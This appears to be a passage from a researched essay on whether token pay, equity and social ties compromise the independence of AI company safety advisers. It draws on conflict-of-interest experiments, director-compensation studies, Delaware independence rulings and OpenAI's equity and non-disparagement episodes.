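Neither refusing pay nor securing it does much about unconscious bias. The agents on a fixed $9, who had secured pay in a small way, were biased, and so were the students in Bonn, who had no client to pay them. The case for preferring refused pay to secured pay must therefore rest on appearances, because the public can understand a one-dollar salary much more easily than a contract with a third party, or on what refusing reveals about the person.

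### Who can afford to advise for nothing

Unpaid advisers usually give a company little of their time. Someone who can spare four hours a month works about six days a year. That may be enough to comment on a policy, but it is hardly enough to check a large set of safety tests, so the adviser will depend on whatever summary the company's staff prepare.

Lack of time may also make bias worse. When Engel and Glöckner split their students by how long each took to make predictions, the faster half showed the bias and the slower half did not. Thinking longer may have helped people correct themselves, or less biased people may have found the question harder and so taken longer. The experiment was not designed to determine which. If thinking longer does help, a busy unpaid adviser could judge less independently than someone the company paid to spend a month on the question.

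Token pay also limits who can serve, as Schuett and colleagues noted about ethics boards. A junior researcher or an engineer between jobs probably can't afford to work for a dollar, though either might know more than a tenured professor about how a company's safety tests fail. Advisers who can all afford to work for nothing may also have much the same friends, funders and opinions.

Moderate pay does not always keep people quiet. Axon, which makes the Taser, offered its ethics board honoraria, and most members still resigned in protest in 2022. An honorarium that someone can give up without hardship makes S small, though not zero, and widens the pool of possible advisers.

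Defenders of token pay can reply that refusing pay is evidence of character, so a post that pays a dollar screens out people who mainly want to get rich.

But those who do apply may want the founder's favour. Imagine a hundred qualified candidates, of whom forty mainly want money, thirty want to be close to the founder, and thirty want only to make AI safer. If the company offers a large salary and picks at random, it has a 30 per cent chance of getting someone who only cares about safety. If it offers a dollar, the forty drop out and that chance rises to 50 per cent, but so does the chance of getting someone who wants to be close to the founder. The numbers are invented, and real people have mixed motives, but any test that excludes only people who mainly want money will raise the proportion of everyone else.

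Turning down a salary also reveals less about a person the less they needed the money, and it reveals almost nothing about a billionaire.

### What a one-dollar salary does to an audience's trust

Companies and advisers usually deal with a conflict of interest by disclosing it, and this can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people generally don't discount biased advice as much as they should, even when they know about the adviser's conflict. They also found that disclosure can make the advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, or because they feel morally free to do so once the audience has been warned.

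Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, replicated this with 97 pairs of people. One person in each pair, the adviser, saw a grid of 900 dots and knew how many were filled in. The other saw only nine dots and earned $5 for estimating the number of filled dots to within ten. The adviser earned $5 if that estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. Advisers overstated the number by 29 dots on average when they knew the other person would not learn about these incentives, and by 92 when they knew the other person would. People who were told about the incentives trusted their advisers less, but they still overestimated by 100 dots, compared with 14 for those who were not told.

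An adviser on token pay discloses that they have no conflict of interest, or at least not a financial one. Sah and Loewenstein tested something close to this in another experiment, where advisers could turn down the incentive to mislead and earn $5 for an accurate estimate instead. When nobody would find out, 63 per cent kept the incentive to mislead, but only 33 per cent did when they would have to disclose their choice. Most of those who turned it down gave an ethical reason. With disclosure, advice from those who turned the incentive down was 14 dots too low on average, while advice from those who kept it was 52 too high. The audience sensibly trusted the advice more when the adviser had turned the incentive down, rating its trust at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 3.1 when the adviser had kept it.

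This is the best evidence in favour of a public one-dollar salary. People who turned down the tempting terms and said so were trusted more, and on average they deserved to be. The prospect of disclosure also led more people to turn down the terms. In a further experiment by Sah and Loewenstein, voluntary disclosure worked about as well as compulsory disclosure, but the audience learned when an adviser had chosen not to disclose. Newspaper readers, by contrast, seldom notice when an adviser's biography doesn't mention pay.

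The comparison with a safety adviser is still imperfect. Advisers in the experiment who gave up the bonus that could bias their advice earned money when the estimate was right instead. Companies don't pay safety advisers for being right, so an adviser on a dollar a year has no financial reason to be accurate. The pairs in the experiment were also strangers who never met, so once an adviser had turned down the bonus, no friendship, shared mission or hope of a grant remained to bias the advice. The argument from the dollar salary mostly depends on there being no other ties, and the experimenters had set up the experiment to exclude them. At a real company, token pay might raise the audience's trust just as much while reducing the bias much less.

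Cain observes, in the doctoral dissertation that includes the 2005 experiment, that most people think of conflicts of interest as a matter of corruption, in which an expert knowingly misleads others for gain. Anyone who thinks of bias this way will naturally assume that an adviser who takes no money has no reason to mislead. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In medicine, their main concern, disclosed conflicts remain dangerous. According to research reviewed in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, patients trust doctors less if they believe that doctors take gifts from drug companies, while doctors consider such gifts less influential than patients do. Avoiding this suspicion is a real benefit of token pay, whether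 or not it would have been fair.

None of these experiments tested how an audience responds to a token salary, so any claim about its effect is an inference. If people discount advice too little when an adviser discloses a conflict, they will probably discount it even less when nobody mentions the conflict. Refusing pay may also affect the adviser. Someone who has given up a fortune for the sake of honesty might feel that he has already proved himself and check his own opinions less carefully, though this is only a guess. An adviser who wanted to avoid misleading people could disclose, along with his pay, who supports him financially and what else he hopes to get from the company or its founder.

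## What holding or refusing equity does

Refusing equity usually costs an adviser more than refusing a salary, and it removes a different incentive. A salary mainly gives her a reason to keep the role, but shares give her a reason to want the company to grow for as long as she owns them, even after she leaves.

### How shares differ from a salary

A $200,000 cash fee is worth the same whether or not the company succeeds. The same amount in shares of a company valued at $1 billion would be worth $20 million if the company's value reached $100 billion, ignoring dilution, and nothing if it failed.

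Companies usually hand over equity in stages, a practice called vesting. A common schedule lasts four years, and anyone who leaves in the first year gets nothing. Unvested shares work much like future salary, because an employee who loses her job loses them too. Once the shares vest, they belong to her, so she ought to be freer to say what she likes.

An adviser at a private company may not be able to sell her vested shares. They have no public market, so she must wait until the company lists on a stock exchange or arranges a sale, and the company may decide who can take part. Unlike salary she has already received, her vested shares may therefore depend on the company's goodwill for a long time.

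Company directors now get much of their pay in stock. Armour, Gordon and Min's *Directors' Rewards* puts the pay of an outside director at a large American company at about $250,000 a year, with some 60 per cent of it in stock, or 70 per cent at technology companies. Directors usually hold the stock until about a year after they leave. An older study cited in the paper followed directors elected in the mid-1990s and found that a typical swing in the company's share performance changed a director's expected wealth by about $285,000. Most directors would have cared about that sum, even if few needed it to live on.

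### What a delayed release costs a shareholder

Suppose an AI company worth $100 billion is about to release a model. If it releases on time and nothing goes wrong, investors will value it at $120 billion. If it spends three more months fixing a safety problem, it will lose some customers to a competitor and be worth $108 billion. One adviser owns shares worth $1 million today. Another has options to buy the same number of shares at today's price.

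The delay costs each of them $120,000. The shareholder loses a tenth of her holding, which is worth $1.08 million instead of $1.2 million. The option holder loses three-fifths of his profit, which is $80,000 instead of $200,000.

Now suppose that releasing on time carries a probability p of an accident that would cut the company's value to $60 billion and do $400 billion of damage to people outside it, and that the delay would remove this risk. The shareholder does better from an on-time release, on average, as long as

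1.2 − 0.6p > 1.08

which means as long as p is below 20 per cent. The option holder's options are worthless after an accident, but he loses nothing more however far the price falls. He gains from an on-time release as long as 200,000 × (1 − p) is more than 80,000, or p is below 60 per cent. If we count the damage to outsiders as well, the delay is worthwhile once p exceeds 12/460, or about 2.6 per cent.

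| Whose gains and losses count | Delay is better when the chance of an accident exceeds |
|---|---|
| The option holder's | 60% |
| The shareholder's | 20% |
| The shareholder's, if the company must pay for all the damage | 10% |
| Those of all shareholders and outsiders together | 2.6% |

Making the company liable has limited benefit because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, even though a $400 billion bill would bankrupt the company.

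An adviser who held shares or options and put the chance of an accident at 5 per cent would thus have a financial reason to recommend release, even though the delay would be much better for society as a whole. An adviser with no equity would have no financial reason to prefer either course. The figures are invented, and the conflict would disappear if the delay cost the company nothing.

### The case for paying overseers in shares

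Many specialists in corporate governance would nevertheless worry about an overseer with no shares. Elson (1997), in *Director Compensation and the Management-Captured Board*, argued that American boards had become passive because managers chose the directors and could arrange for their removal, while companies paid directors large cash fees regardless of how well the company did. Directors therefore risked a comfortable income only by challenging the chief executive.

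Elson illustrated the growth of these fees with companies that later got into trouble. In 1979, for example, IBM paid its directors $15,000 a year plus $300 a meeting. By 1993 the annual fee was $55,000, and a director who had served five years could retire with a lifelong pension of half that amount. Elson thought such pensions were particularly harmful because they rewarded directors for staying on good terms with management long enough to collect.

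Elson's remedy was to pay directors mainly in shares they could not sell until they left the board. Managers might still choose the directors, but a director who let them run the company badly would now lose money too. In terms of the cost-of-dissent model, he was trying to raise the value of speaking up more than to lower its cost.

An adviser on a dollar a year doesn't receive the cash fees that Elson objected to, but also lacks the equity stake he wanted to replace them with. Unpaid oversight has an old precedent in American law, which once gave directors no right to pay. But those directors were usually major shareholders, who worked for nothing because they were looking after their own property.

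Elson's view was influential. A commission of the National Association of Corporate Directors that included him recommended in 1995 that companies pay directors largely in stock and abolish their pensions. Hoffer Kaback argued in the magazine *Directors & Boards* that cash was better. Elson replied in *The director as employee of management* that Kaback had ignored the problem of passive boards, which stock was supposed to solve. Albert Dunlap, a chief executive also on the commission, went further and said that a director unwilling to take all his pay in stock did not believe in the company.

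Dunlap went on to run Sunbeam, a maker of household appliances, where the outside directors, including Elson, took their pay in shares. The board dismissed Dunlap in June 1998, as Elson's theory would predict, but by then Sunbeam had published badly misleading accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission later accused Dunlap of fraud, and he settled without admitting wrongdoing. Holding shares may have helped the directors to act once the trouble was public, but it had not led them to find it in time.

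The statistical evidence mostly shows that directors own more stock in companies that do well. Elson compared 110 companies from the top and bottom of *Fortune*'s survey of corporate reputations, and found that the outside directors of the admired ones were much more likely to have substantial holdings. Donald Hambrick, a professor of management, reported a similar pattern in Chief Executive's *Better Boards*. He and a colleague matched companies that had beaten their industries over ten years with companies that had lagged. At the start of the period, the median outside director owned $470,000 of stock in the first group and $80,000 in the second. One director, a retired chief executive with about half a million dollars at stake, told Hambrick of losing sleep when the company faced a challenge, and said people should want this from their directors.

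*Board Equity Ownership and Its Impact on Corporate Performance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) covered 2,137 companies worldwide and associated increases in directors' equity holdings with higher shareholder returns over five years.

Such correlations are hard to interpret because directors may buy shares when they expect the company to prosper, and a holding measured in dollars grows when the share price does. Hambrick avoided the price problem by measuring holdings at the start, and he doubted that directors could foresee ten years of success. Bhagat and Tookes (2011), in *Voluntary and mandatory skin in the game*, approached the problem of directors' expectations by separating the shares that companies required directors to own from those the directors chose to own. In data on nearly all S&P 500 companies for 2003 and 2005, only the voluntary holdings predicted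 better performance a year later.

Bhagat and Tookes concluded that voluntary holdings motivate directors, and that required holdings show no further benefit because companies already set them at about the best level. A sceptic could argue instead that if shares made directors vigilant, required shares should do so too, and that the pattern may arise only because confident directors buy more. The one-dollar adviser has likewise chosen to own nothing, so any independence the adviser shows might explain that choice rather than result from it.

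The claim that share-owning directors stand up to management has better support. Bhagat, Carey and Elson (1999), in *Director ownership, corporate performance, and management turnover*, studied American companies between 1992 and 1996 and found that boards whose outside directors owned more stock were more likely to replace the chief executive when performance was poor. A 2008 study by Bhagat and Bolton, cited by Bhagat and Tookes, found the same pattern. A rising share price can't easily explain this, because these companies were doing badly. Directors with large holdings may also have had more votes or closer links with other big investors, so motivation may not be the only explanation. Still, dismissing a chief executive is about as clear a sign of independence from management as a board can give.

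### Shares and the accounts that an overseer approves

Overseeing the accounts is closer to a safety adviser's job, because it requires accurate reporting of things that may hurt the share price. *Are Independent Audit Committee Members Objective?* (Magilke, Mayhew and Pike, 2009) describes an experimental market in which students played members of an audit committee, the group of directors that supervises a company's financial reporting. Some students had no stock-linked pay, some had pay linked to the wealth of current shareholders, and some had pay linked to the wealth of future shareholders.

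Students with no stock-linked pay were the most objective. Those whose pay was tied to current shareholders' interests preferred accounts that made the company look too good, which helps people who are about to sell, while those whose pay was tied to future shareholders' interests preferred accounts that were too gloomy, which helps people who are about to buy. So giving overseers a stake in the company doesn't determine whose interests they will favor, because shareholders want different things.

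Magilke and colleagues measured which reports students preferred, while Moore and colleagues measured what people believed. The results can therefore be consistent, even though Moore and colleagues found that the form of an agent's pay made no significant difference to private estimates. A student could have known which report was accurate and still preferred the profitable one. The experiment by Magilke and colleagues is good evidence that stock can distort what an overseer approves, but it doesn't settle whether stock distorts what the overseer thinks.

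Studies of real audit committees support the same conclusion, though less decisively. Archambeault, DeZoort and Hermanson (2008), in *Audit Committee Incentive Compensation and Accounting Restatements*, compared 153 companies that had to correct their published accounts because of error or fraud with 153 similar companies that did not. They expected short-term stock options for committee members to be associated with more corrections and long-term options with fewer, but both were associated with more. This casts doubt on the idea that a longer wait before cashing in is enough to make stock pay safe. However, companies that give options to their audit committees may be aggressive in other ways, which could explain some of the association. Ordinary shares might also have done less harm, because options reward a rise in the share price without punishing a fall.

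Keune and Johnstone (2015), in *Audit Committee Incentives and the Resolution of Detected Misstatements*, examined errors that had already been found. Where committee members had more short-term options, managers were more likely to get away with leaving an error uncorrected when correcting it would have pushed profits below analysts' forecasts. Where members had more long-term options, managers were more likely to leave errors that understated profits. These are roughly the two biases that the students showed, but in companies with real money at stake. A safety adviser could do something similar by agreeing that a known problem was too small to delay the launch, without hiding a test result.

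### Whose interest the overseer is meant to serve

Elson and his critics were mostly concerned with different conflicts. He wanted directors to take the shareholders' side against lazy or greedy managers, and owning shares probably does help with that. The audit studies concern overseers who should be fair to everyone who relies on a company's accounts, including prospective shareholders. American rules already treat the two roles differently. Magilke and colleagues point out that an outside auditor who owns stock in a client violates independence rules, but many people think it is good for the directors who oversee that auditor to own some.

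The people a safety adviser is supposed to protect may never own shares. Armour and colleagues examined a similar problem in corporate compliance, the work of making sure a company obeys the law. Oil spills, money laundering and wrongly marketed drugs hurt outsiders, and the company often pays for only part of the damage. Armour and colleagues argue that stock pay can weaken directors' interest in preventing such harm when prevention costs shareholders more than it saves them. The effect is worse if directors expect to sell before the harm comes to light, or if they hold options and so escape most of the loss.

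*Taking Compliance Seriously*, by the same three authors, makes the point about executives. Money spent on compliance pays off over many years, but executives care mainly about the share price up to the day they expect to sell. Safety research is much the same, because a company pays for it now and the benefit is often preventing an accident that would have happened at some unknown later date.

Elson's evidence can't rebut this objection, because he and the researchers who followed him judged boards largely by returns to shareholders. A company that made money by imposing risks on the public would have counted as a success. The case for equity is therefore much weaker for a safety adviser than for an ordinary director.

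A large equity holding can still give an adviser a reason to worry about safety, because some safety failures would ruin the company as well as hurt other people. In the example of the delayed release, the shareholder and the public both prefer delay once the chance of an accident exceeds 20 per cent. They disagree about smaller risks, which an adviser will probably have to judge far more often.

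Armour and colleagues would deal with the problem by taking back some of a director's stock after a serious compliance failure. A company could adapt this for a safety adviser by giving her shares she would forfeit if a model caused serious harm within, say, ten years. Unlike a salary of a dollar a year, such shares would reward caution. But they would also give her a reason to hide a failure, and someone would have to decide fairly whether it was her fault. Refusing equity altogether is simpler and easier for outsiders to check.

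### Altman's claim to own no equity

The best-known claim of this kind came from Sam Altman, who as chief executive of OpenAI had far more power than an adviser. When Senator John Kennedy asked him at a Senate hearing in May 2023 whether he made a lot of money, Altman replied that OpenAI paid him enough for health insurance and that he had no equity in the company.

Altman did have an indirect stake in OpenAI. According to OpenAI's website, a fund run by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to lead, made a small investment in the company before he worked there full-time. His stake was hardly enough to influence someone with his wealth.

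Altman's investments in other companies mattered more. In June 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* valued his known holdings at $2.8 billion or more. They included a large stake in Reddit, which had agreed a month earlier to let OpenAI use its users' posts. Reddit's share price jumped at the news, and the *Journal* calculated that Altman's stake gained $69 million. OpenAI said its chief operating officer had led the negotiations and its independent directors had approved the deal, which is how a company should handle such a conflict. Even so, Altman had gained a great deal from one of OpenAI's contracts without holding equity in the company.

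The dispute over the OpenAI Startup Fund was about control more than profit. OpenAI announced the fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, with $175 million from Microsoft and other outside investors. In February 2024, Dan Primack of Axios reported that Altman, not OpenAI, legally owned the fund. OpenAI said this was a quick, temporary way to set it up and that Altman had no financial interest in it. By April, OpenAI had transferred control to Ian Hathaway, who helped run the fund.

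Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, said on a podcast the following May that he had not told the board he owned the fund, even though he constantly presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company.

Toner and OpenAI could both be right, because someone can own a fund on paper, take none of its profits, and still fail to mention it. A fund that paid Altman no profits gave him no equity-like reason to favour OpenAI's growth. But whoever controlled it could choose which start-ups received money and early access to OpenAI's technology, a power many people in the industry would value. The board also had to decide whether Altman had a conflict of interest, and could hardly do so without knowing about the fund.

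Some investors saw Altman's lack of shares as a defect. In September 2024, while OpenAI was planning to change its legal structure, several news organisations reported that its board was discussing a stake for him, and Bloomberg gave a figure of 7 per cent. Altman told staff that no giant stake was planned, but that investors had been concerned about his having none. They were making the same argument as Elson, because they wanted him to gain and lose along with them. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025 without giving Altman any shares. Its business became a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit.

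While he owned no direct equity, Altman released ChatGPT to the public and raised tens of billions of dollars to build larger models. This lack of direct equity does not seem to have made him indifferent to growth. A founder may want his company to win for fame or power, or because he believes it will do more good than its competitors.

### How OpenAI used vested equity to prevent criticism

Equity can restrict what employees say after they leave a company. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose equity they had already earned. This equity consisted of profit participation units, which entitled holders to a share of future profits. For many employees, the units were worth far more than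 their salaries.

In the cost-of-dissent model, someone who has resigned has no pay and little access left to lose. OpenAI's agreement still put their equity at risk, although it had vested and should have been safe. A former employee with a new job and no further need of OpenAI's good opinion could still lose most of what she owned by criticising its safety practices in a newspaper.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, although he expected to lose his equity as a result. By his account, that equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. The *New York Times* later valued the equity at about $1.7 million.

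Kokotajlo's refusal is much stronger evidence of character than a one-dollar salary. He gave up money that he had already earned and that his family would miss, whereas an adviser who takes no shares at the outset may never have been offered any. Few people would do what he did, so a company can expect such a clause to keep most people quiet. We can't infer from the silence of those who signed what they thought of OpenAI, since some may have had no complaints and others may have needed the money.

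OpenAI backed down within days of Piper's report. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have existed, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. Piper then published company documents containing similar provisions that Altman had signed, though he may not have read them closely. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. Kokotajlo could therefore keep the equity he had been ready to lose.

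OpenAI's threat to take equity from former employees could silence them even though the company had never carried it out. A former employee who expects to lose her equity will keep quiet, which gives the company no reason to take it. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the companies not to punish criticism about risk by withholding vested benefits.

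Elson's proposal assumed that directors would own their shares securely. A director who votes against the chief executive may lose her seat but keeps her stock, which is why owning it can make her braver. Equity that managers can cancel has the opposite effect, because the more of it she has, the more she needs their approval. Such equity is closer to the salaries that Hamilton feared the legislature might cut. Armour and colleagues also want companies to be able to take equity back, but from directors who fail to prevent wrongdoing, whereas OpenAI's agreement threatened the equity of people who might have exposed it.

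If an in-house adviser accepts shares, the terms therefore matter as much as the amount. She would be safer if her contract guaranteed that criticism could not affect her vested shares, and that she could join, on the same terms as current staff, any share sale the company arranged. Without the second guarantee, the company could leave her with shares that nobody was allowed to buy.

### Rules on what overseers may own

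A few AI companies limit the holdings of those who oversee them. Anthropic describes the members of the trust that chooses most of its directors as financially disinterested. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that only a minority of its nonprofit's directors could have a financial stake in that arm at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. The second rule is more useful because it keeps conflicted directors out of the decisions where the conflict matters and lets them contribute to the rest. But it depends on directors disclosing what they own and control, which is why Toner's complaint was serious.

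Both rules apply to people with formal power over a company. Advisers such as Hendrycks have mostly set and announced their own terms, so the public depends on the adviser to say if anything changes. A promise to take no equity from a company also means less once its shares are publicly traded, because the adviser can buy some. A better promise would cover the company's shares from any source, as well as shares in its main suppliers and competitors.

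Even a complete ban on personal holdings would leave some overseers with an interest in the share price. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about 26 per cent of the business after the 2025 restructuring, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It plans to spend its wealth on causes such as curing diseases. If a delayed release cut the company's value by a tenth, the foundation would have $13 billion less to give away. A director who owned no shares and cared nothing for money might therefore still be reluctant to delay a release for three more months of testing.

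## Ties that remain when no money changes hands

An adviser who refuses pay and equity may still have other reasons to please the company. The argument from the dollar salary therefore depends on its fourth premise, that no other tie of comparable strength remains. Nobody seems to have tested that premise on AI safety advisers, but there is plenty of evidence about company directors. Stock exchanges and courts have had to decide which ties compromise a director's independence, and economists have studied how boards behave when their members know the chief executive socially.

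### The stock exchanges' tests

The two main American stock exchanges, the NYSE and Nasdaq, require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Each company's own board decides whether a director has a relationship that would compromise her independence, but certain ties automatically prevent her from counting as independent.

| Tie | NYSE | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| Worked for the company | Disqualifies for three years | Disqualifies for three years |
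| Pay from the company, apart from fees for board service | Disqualifies if above $120,000 in any twelve months of the last three years | The same |
| Fees for serving on the board and its committees | Ignored | Ignored |
| Shares in the company | No bar in themselves, even if the holding is large | No bar in themselves |
| Payments between the company and another organisation | Disqualify an employee of an organisation whose dealings with the company exceed $1 million or 2% of its revenue, whichever is greater | Disqualify a partner, controlling owner or executive if they exceed $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater |
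| Company gifts to a charity that the director runs | Not counted as payments, but the company must disclose them above $1 million or 2% of the charity's revenue, whichever is greater | Counted as payments, with the same limits |

Both exchanges also consider close relatives. The NYSE's definition of family covers in-laws and anyone who shares the director's home, except domestic staff. It doesn't cover a longtime friend who lives elsewhere.

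Both exchanges exclude fees for board service from the $120,000 payment threshold, so a director could collect $250,000 a year for sitting on the board and still pass. The threshold applies to other payments, such as those from a consulting contract that a chief executive could award to a friendly director and withdraw from a difficult one.

If these tests applied to safety advisers, one who took a dollar a year would easily pass the pay test. She might pass the rest of the NYSE test even if the company supported her in another way. Suppose she runs a charity with revenue of $10 million, of which the company gives $900,000. She would fail Nasdaq's test, because its limit for her charity would be $500,000. On the NYSE, the gift wouldn't automatically disqualify her or require disclosure, because it is below $1 million. The board would still have to consider whether the gift mattered, though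 it would be judging its own company's gift.

The tests are also purely backward-looking. They disqualify an adviser who left the company two years ago but not one who hopes to join it next year. The NYSE acknowledges that its list can't anticipate every conflict and tells boards to consider all the relevant facts. Because the NYSE is concerned with independence from management, an adviser could meet all its rules and still not be independent of a founder who owned most of the shares.

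### Friendship and gratitude in the Delaware courts

Delaware judges usually examine directors' friendships when a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to pursue it. To proceed without the board, the shareholder must give the court reason to doubt that enough of the directors could decide impartially. If the case goes ahead, the board may appoint a special committee to investigate it and recommend whether to drop it.

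Oracle, the software company, appointed such a committee after shareholders accused its founder, Larry Ellison, and three other directors of selling shares knowing that bad results were coming. The committee's two members, Joseph Grundfest and Hector Garcia-Molina, had joined the board after the sales. They wrote a report of more than a thousand pages and recommended dropping the case. Both were professors at Stanford, and *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, the court's 2003 opinion, describes the ties that then emerged between the university and the accused directors. One of the directors was also a Stanford professor and had taught Grundfest as a doctoral student. Another came from a family that had given Stanford millions. Ellison had also given it money and had discussed giving much more.

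Grundfest and Garcia-Molina had tenure, so Stanford could hardly have punished them for an unwelcome conclusion. They had charged $250 an hour, less than they could earn elsewhere, and had offered to give up even that if the court thought it compromised them. The judge, Leo Strine, still ruled that they had failed to establish their independence. They had to decide whether to accuse a colleague and two benefactors of serious wrongdoing, and he thought that people in their position might find it hard to consider only the evidence, though he did not accuse them of dishonesty. "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus," he wrote. According to FindLaw's *Fiduciary Fallout*, the court accepted that personal relationships, as well as economic ones, can compromise a director.

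This is the closest the law has come to ruling on the one-dollar adviser. Two people with secure jobs offered to work for nothing, and the court said that this wasn't enough. A compromising tie gives outsiders a reason not to rely on someone's opinion, but the opinion can still be right. Theirs may well have been, since in 2004 Strine, with more of the evidence before him, gave judgment for Ellison and Oracle's finance chief without a trial.

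*Beam v. Stewart* (2004) had the opposite outcome. Monica Beam, a shareholder in Martha Stewart's media company, sued Stewart over a scandal about her private share dealing that had harmed the company. Beam argued that Stewart's friends on the board could not fairly decide whether to sue her. One of them, Darla Moore, had gone to a wedding party with Stewart, and a magazine had written about their friendship. Delaware's Supreme Court required facts suggesting that a director "would be more willing to risk his or her reputation than risk the relationship". According to *Recent Delaware Supreme Court decision clarifies definition of independence of directors* (2005), the court held that "mere personal friendship" was not enough on its own, even though Stewart controlled 94 per cent of the votes.

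The different burdens of proof help reconcile the two rulings. Oracle's committee had to prove that it was independent, whereas Beam had to show reason to doubt that Stewart's directors were. The same friendship could therefore defeat a director's claim to independence under the first rule without changing the outcome under the second. The stricter Oracle rule seems fair when a company or an adviser invites the public to rely on the adviser's independence, because outsiders cannot investigate the adviser's friendships and the company chose to advertise the independence.

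Gratitude mattered more than friendship in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder sued, but a lower court found that he was one director short of showing that the board couldn't judge the claim impartially. The disputed director, W. J. Rankin, had started his career as assistant to the chief executive's father and predecessor, and had risen to finance chief before retiring in 2014. The family had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 for a local college, which named a building after Rankin.

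The lower court had been impressed that Rankin once voted against the family, on whether the chief executive should also chair the board. The Supreme Court thought that deciding whether to sue the man whose family had made Rankin's career was a much harder test of loyalty. So an adviser's record of small disagreements with a founder is weak evidence that she would oppose him over something that could ruin him. The three-year limit in the exchanges' tests also looks arbitrary here, because by late 2017 Rankin's old job would no longer have disqualified him, even though his name was still on the building.

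In a later case, in January 2024, a Delaware judge cancelled the pay package, worth about $56 billion, that Tesla had granted to Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, partly because the people who negotiated it for Tesla were too close to him. Tesla's general counsel had been Musk's divorce lawyer and admired him so much that he wept while giving evidence. The state's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025, ruling that cancellation was the wrong remedy.

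By then Delaware's legislature had made such ties harder to use in court. Senate Bill 21, which became law in March 2025, covers deals in which a director, manager or controlling shareholder has a personal interest. If a listed company's board determines that a director meets the exchange's independence test, and he isn't a party to the deal, the court must presume he is disinterested. Where the conflict involves a controlling shareholder, the board must also apply the test to the director's ties with that shareholder. An opponent can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing a material interest or relationship. Shareholders argued in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy* that parts of the statute took away powers the state's constitution gives its courts, but the Delaware Supreme Court upheld it in early 2026.

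Under the statute, passing the exchange's test carries more weight in court, but the test is no better at detecting friendship. Legislators worried that companies would leave Delaware, as Tesla had, and wanted boards to know in advance which approvals would survive a lawsuit. Those are reasonable grounds for a clear rule, but they don't affect how much the public should trust a safety adviser.

### What happens when directors know the chief executive

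Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It Pays to Have Friends*, examined the boards of America's hundred largest companies between 1996 and 2005. They counted a director as socially dependent if he or she had two or more things in common with the chief executive, such as a university, a home region, military service, an academic discipline or a mutual acquaintance. Under the usual rules, 87 per cent of the boards were independent, but only 62 per cent were when social ties also counted. Boards that were independent by both measures paid the chief executive roughly $3.3 million a year less than boards that met only the usual rules, and linked both pay and dismissal more closely to performance.

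Sharing a home region is a crude measure of friendship. Powerful chief executives might also get both high pay and friendly boards, without either causing the other. Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, dealt with part of this problem by studying changes in board membership at S&P 1500 companies after directors died or retired, events that companies mostly don't time to suit the chief executive. Companies were worth less when their directors had more ties to the chief executive, especially where shareholders had few other ways to restrain management. Companies with more of these ties also made more acquisitions that lost shareholders money.

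An experiment gives more direct evidence that friendship affects directors' decisions. In *Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?*, Rose, Rose, Norman and colleagues (2014) asked experienced directors to consider an invented company whose chief executive would earn a bonus if it cut research spending. Directors who read that they were friends with the chief executive approved larger cuts. The cuts were larger still if they also read that the company had disclosed the friendship, which fits the finding by Cain and colleagues that disclosure can make advisers feel freer to give biased advice. A real friendship would presumably have had more effect than an imagined one.

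These results suggest that independent directors should improve companies, but when Bhagat and Black (2002) compared 934 large American companies over roughly a decade in *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, those with more independent boards did no better. Investors do seem to value these directors, however. In *The Value of Independent Directors*, Nguyen and Nielsen (2010) studied sudden deaths, which remove a director for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects. When an independent director died, the share price fell by 0.85 per cent on average. That is $8.5 million for a company worth $1 billion, a large sum for one part-time director.

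The studies conflict partly because they define "independent" differently. Bhagat and Black classified directors by their formal ties, so their independent directors would have included many whom Hwang and Kim would call socially dependent. If only some of the directors labelled independent behave independently, a comparison based on that label will understate the effect of actual independence.

Companies also change their boards in response to trouble. Suppose independent directors raise a company's annual return by one percentage point, but companies tend to appoint them after a setback that keeps returns one point lower. The two effects cancel out, and a researcher comparing companies sees no benefit. Bhagat and Black found that companies with low profits made their boards more independent. They tried to correct for this statistically, but such corrections are seldom complete.

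Studying sudden deaths avoids that problem, but a company that loses a director also loses her experience, her contacts and some of its board's time. The fall in the share price reflects everything investors thought she was worth, and her independence may be only part of that. Nguyen and Nielsen found that the fall depended on how independent the director was, which suggests that independence accounts for some of it.

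The studies also measured different outcomes. A friend on the board can help the chief executive directly, at the company's expense, when setting his pay, and the effect of social ties is clear there. A company's return over ten years depends on its products, its competitors and luck, so any effect of the board is hard to see. Deciding whether a founder may release a model on time is more like setting his pay, since he wants a particular answer and the adviser knows what it is. Social ties therefore probably matter for a safety adviser too, though these studies, like Elson's, judged boards by what was good for shareholders.

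### The ties a safety adviser is likely to have

Almost every AI safety adviser would count as socially dependent by Hwang and Kim's measure, which requires only two things in common. A machine-learning researcher who advises the founder of an AI company probably shares a discipline and an industry with him. It is more useful to ask what the adviser would lose, or fail to notice, because of a particular tie.

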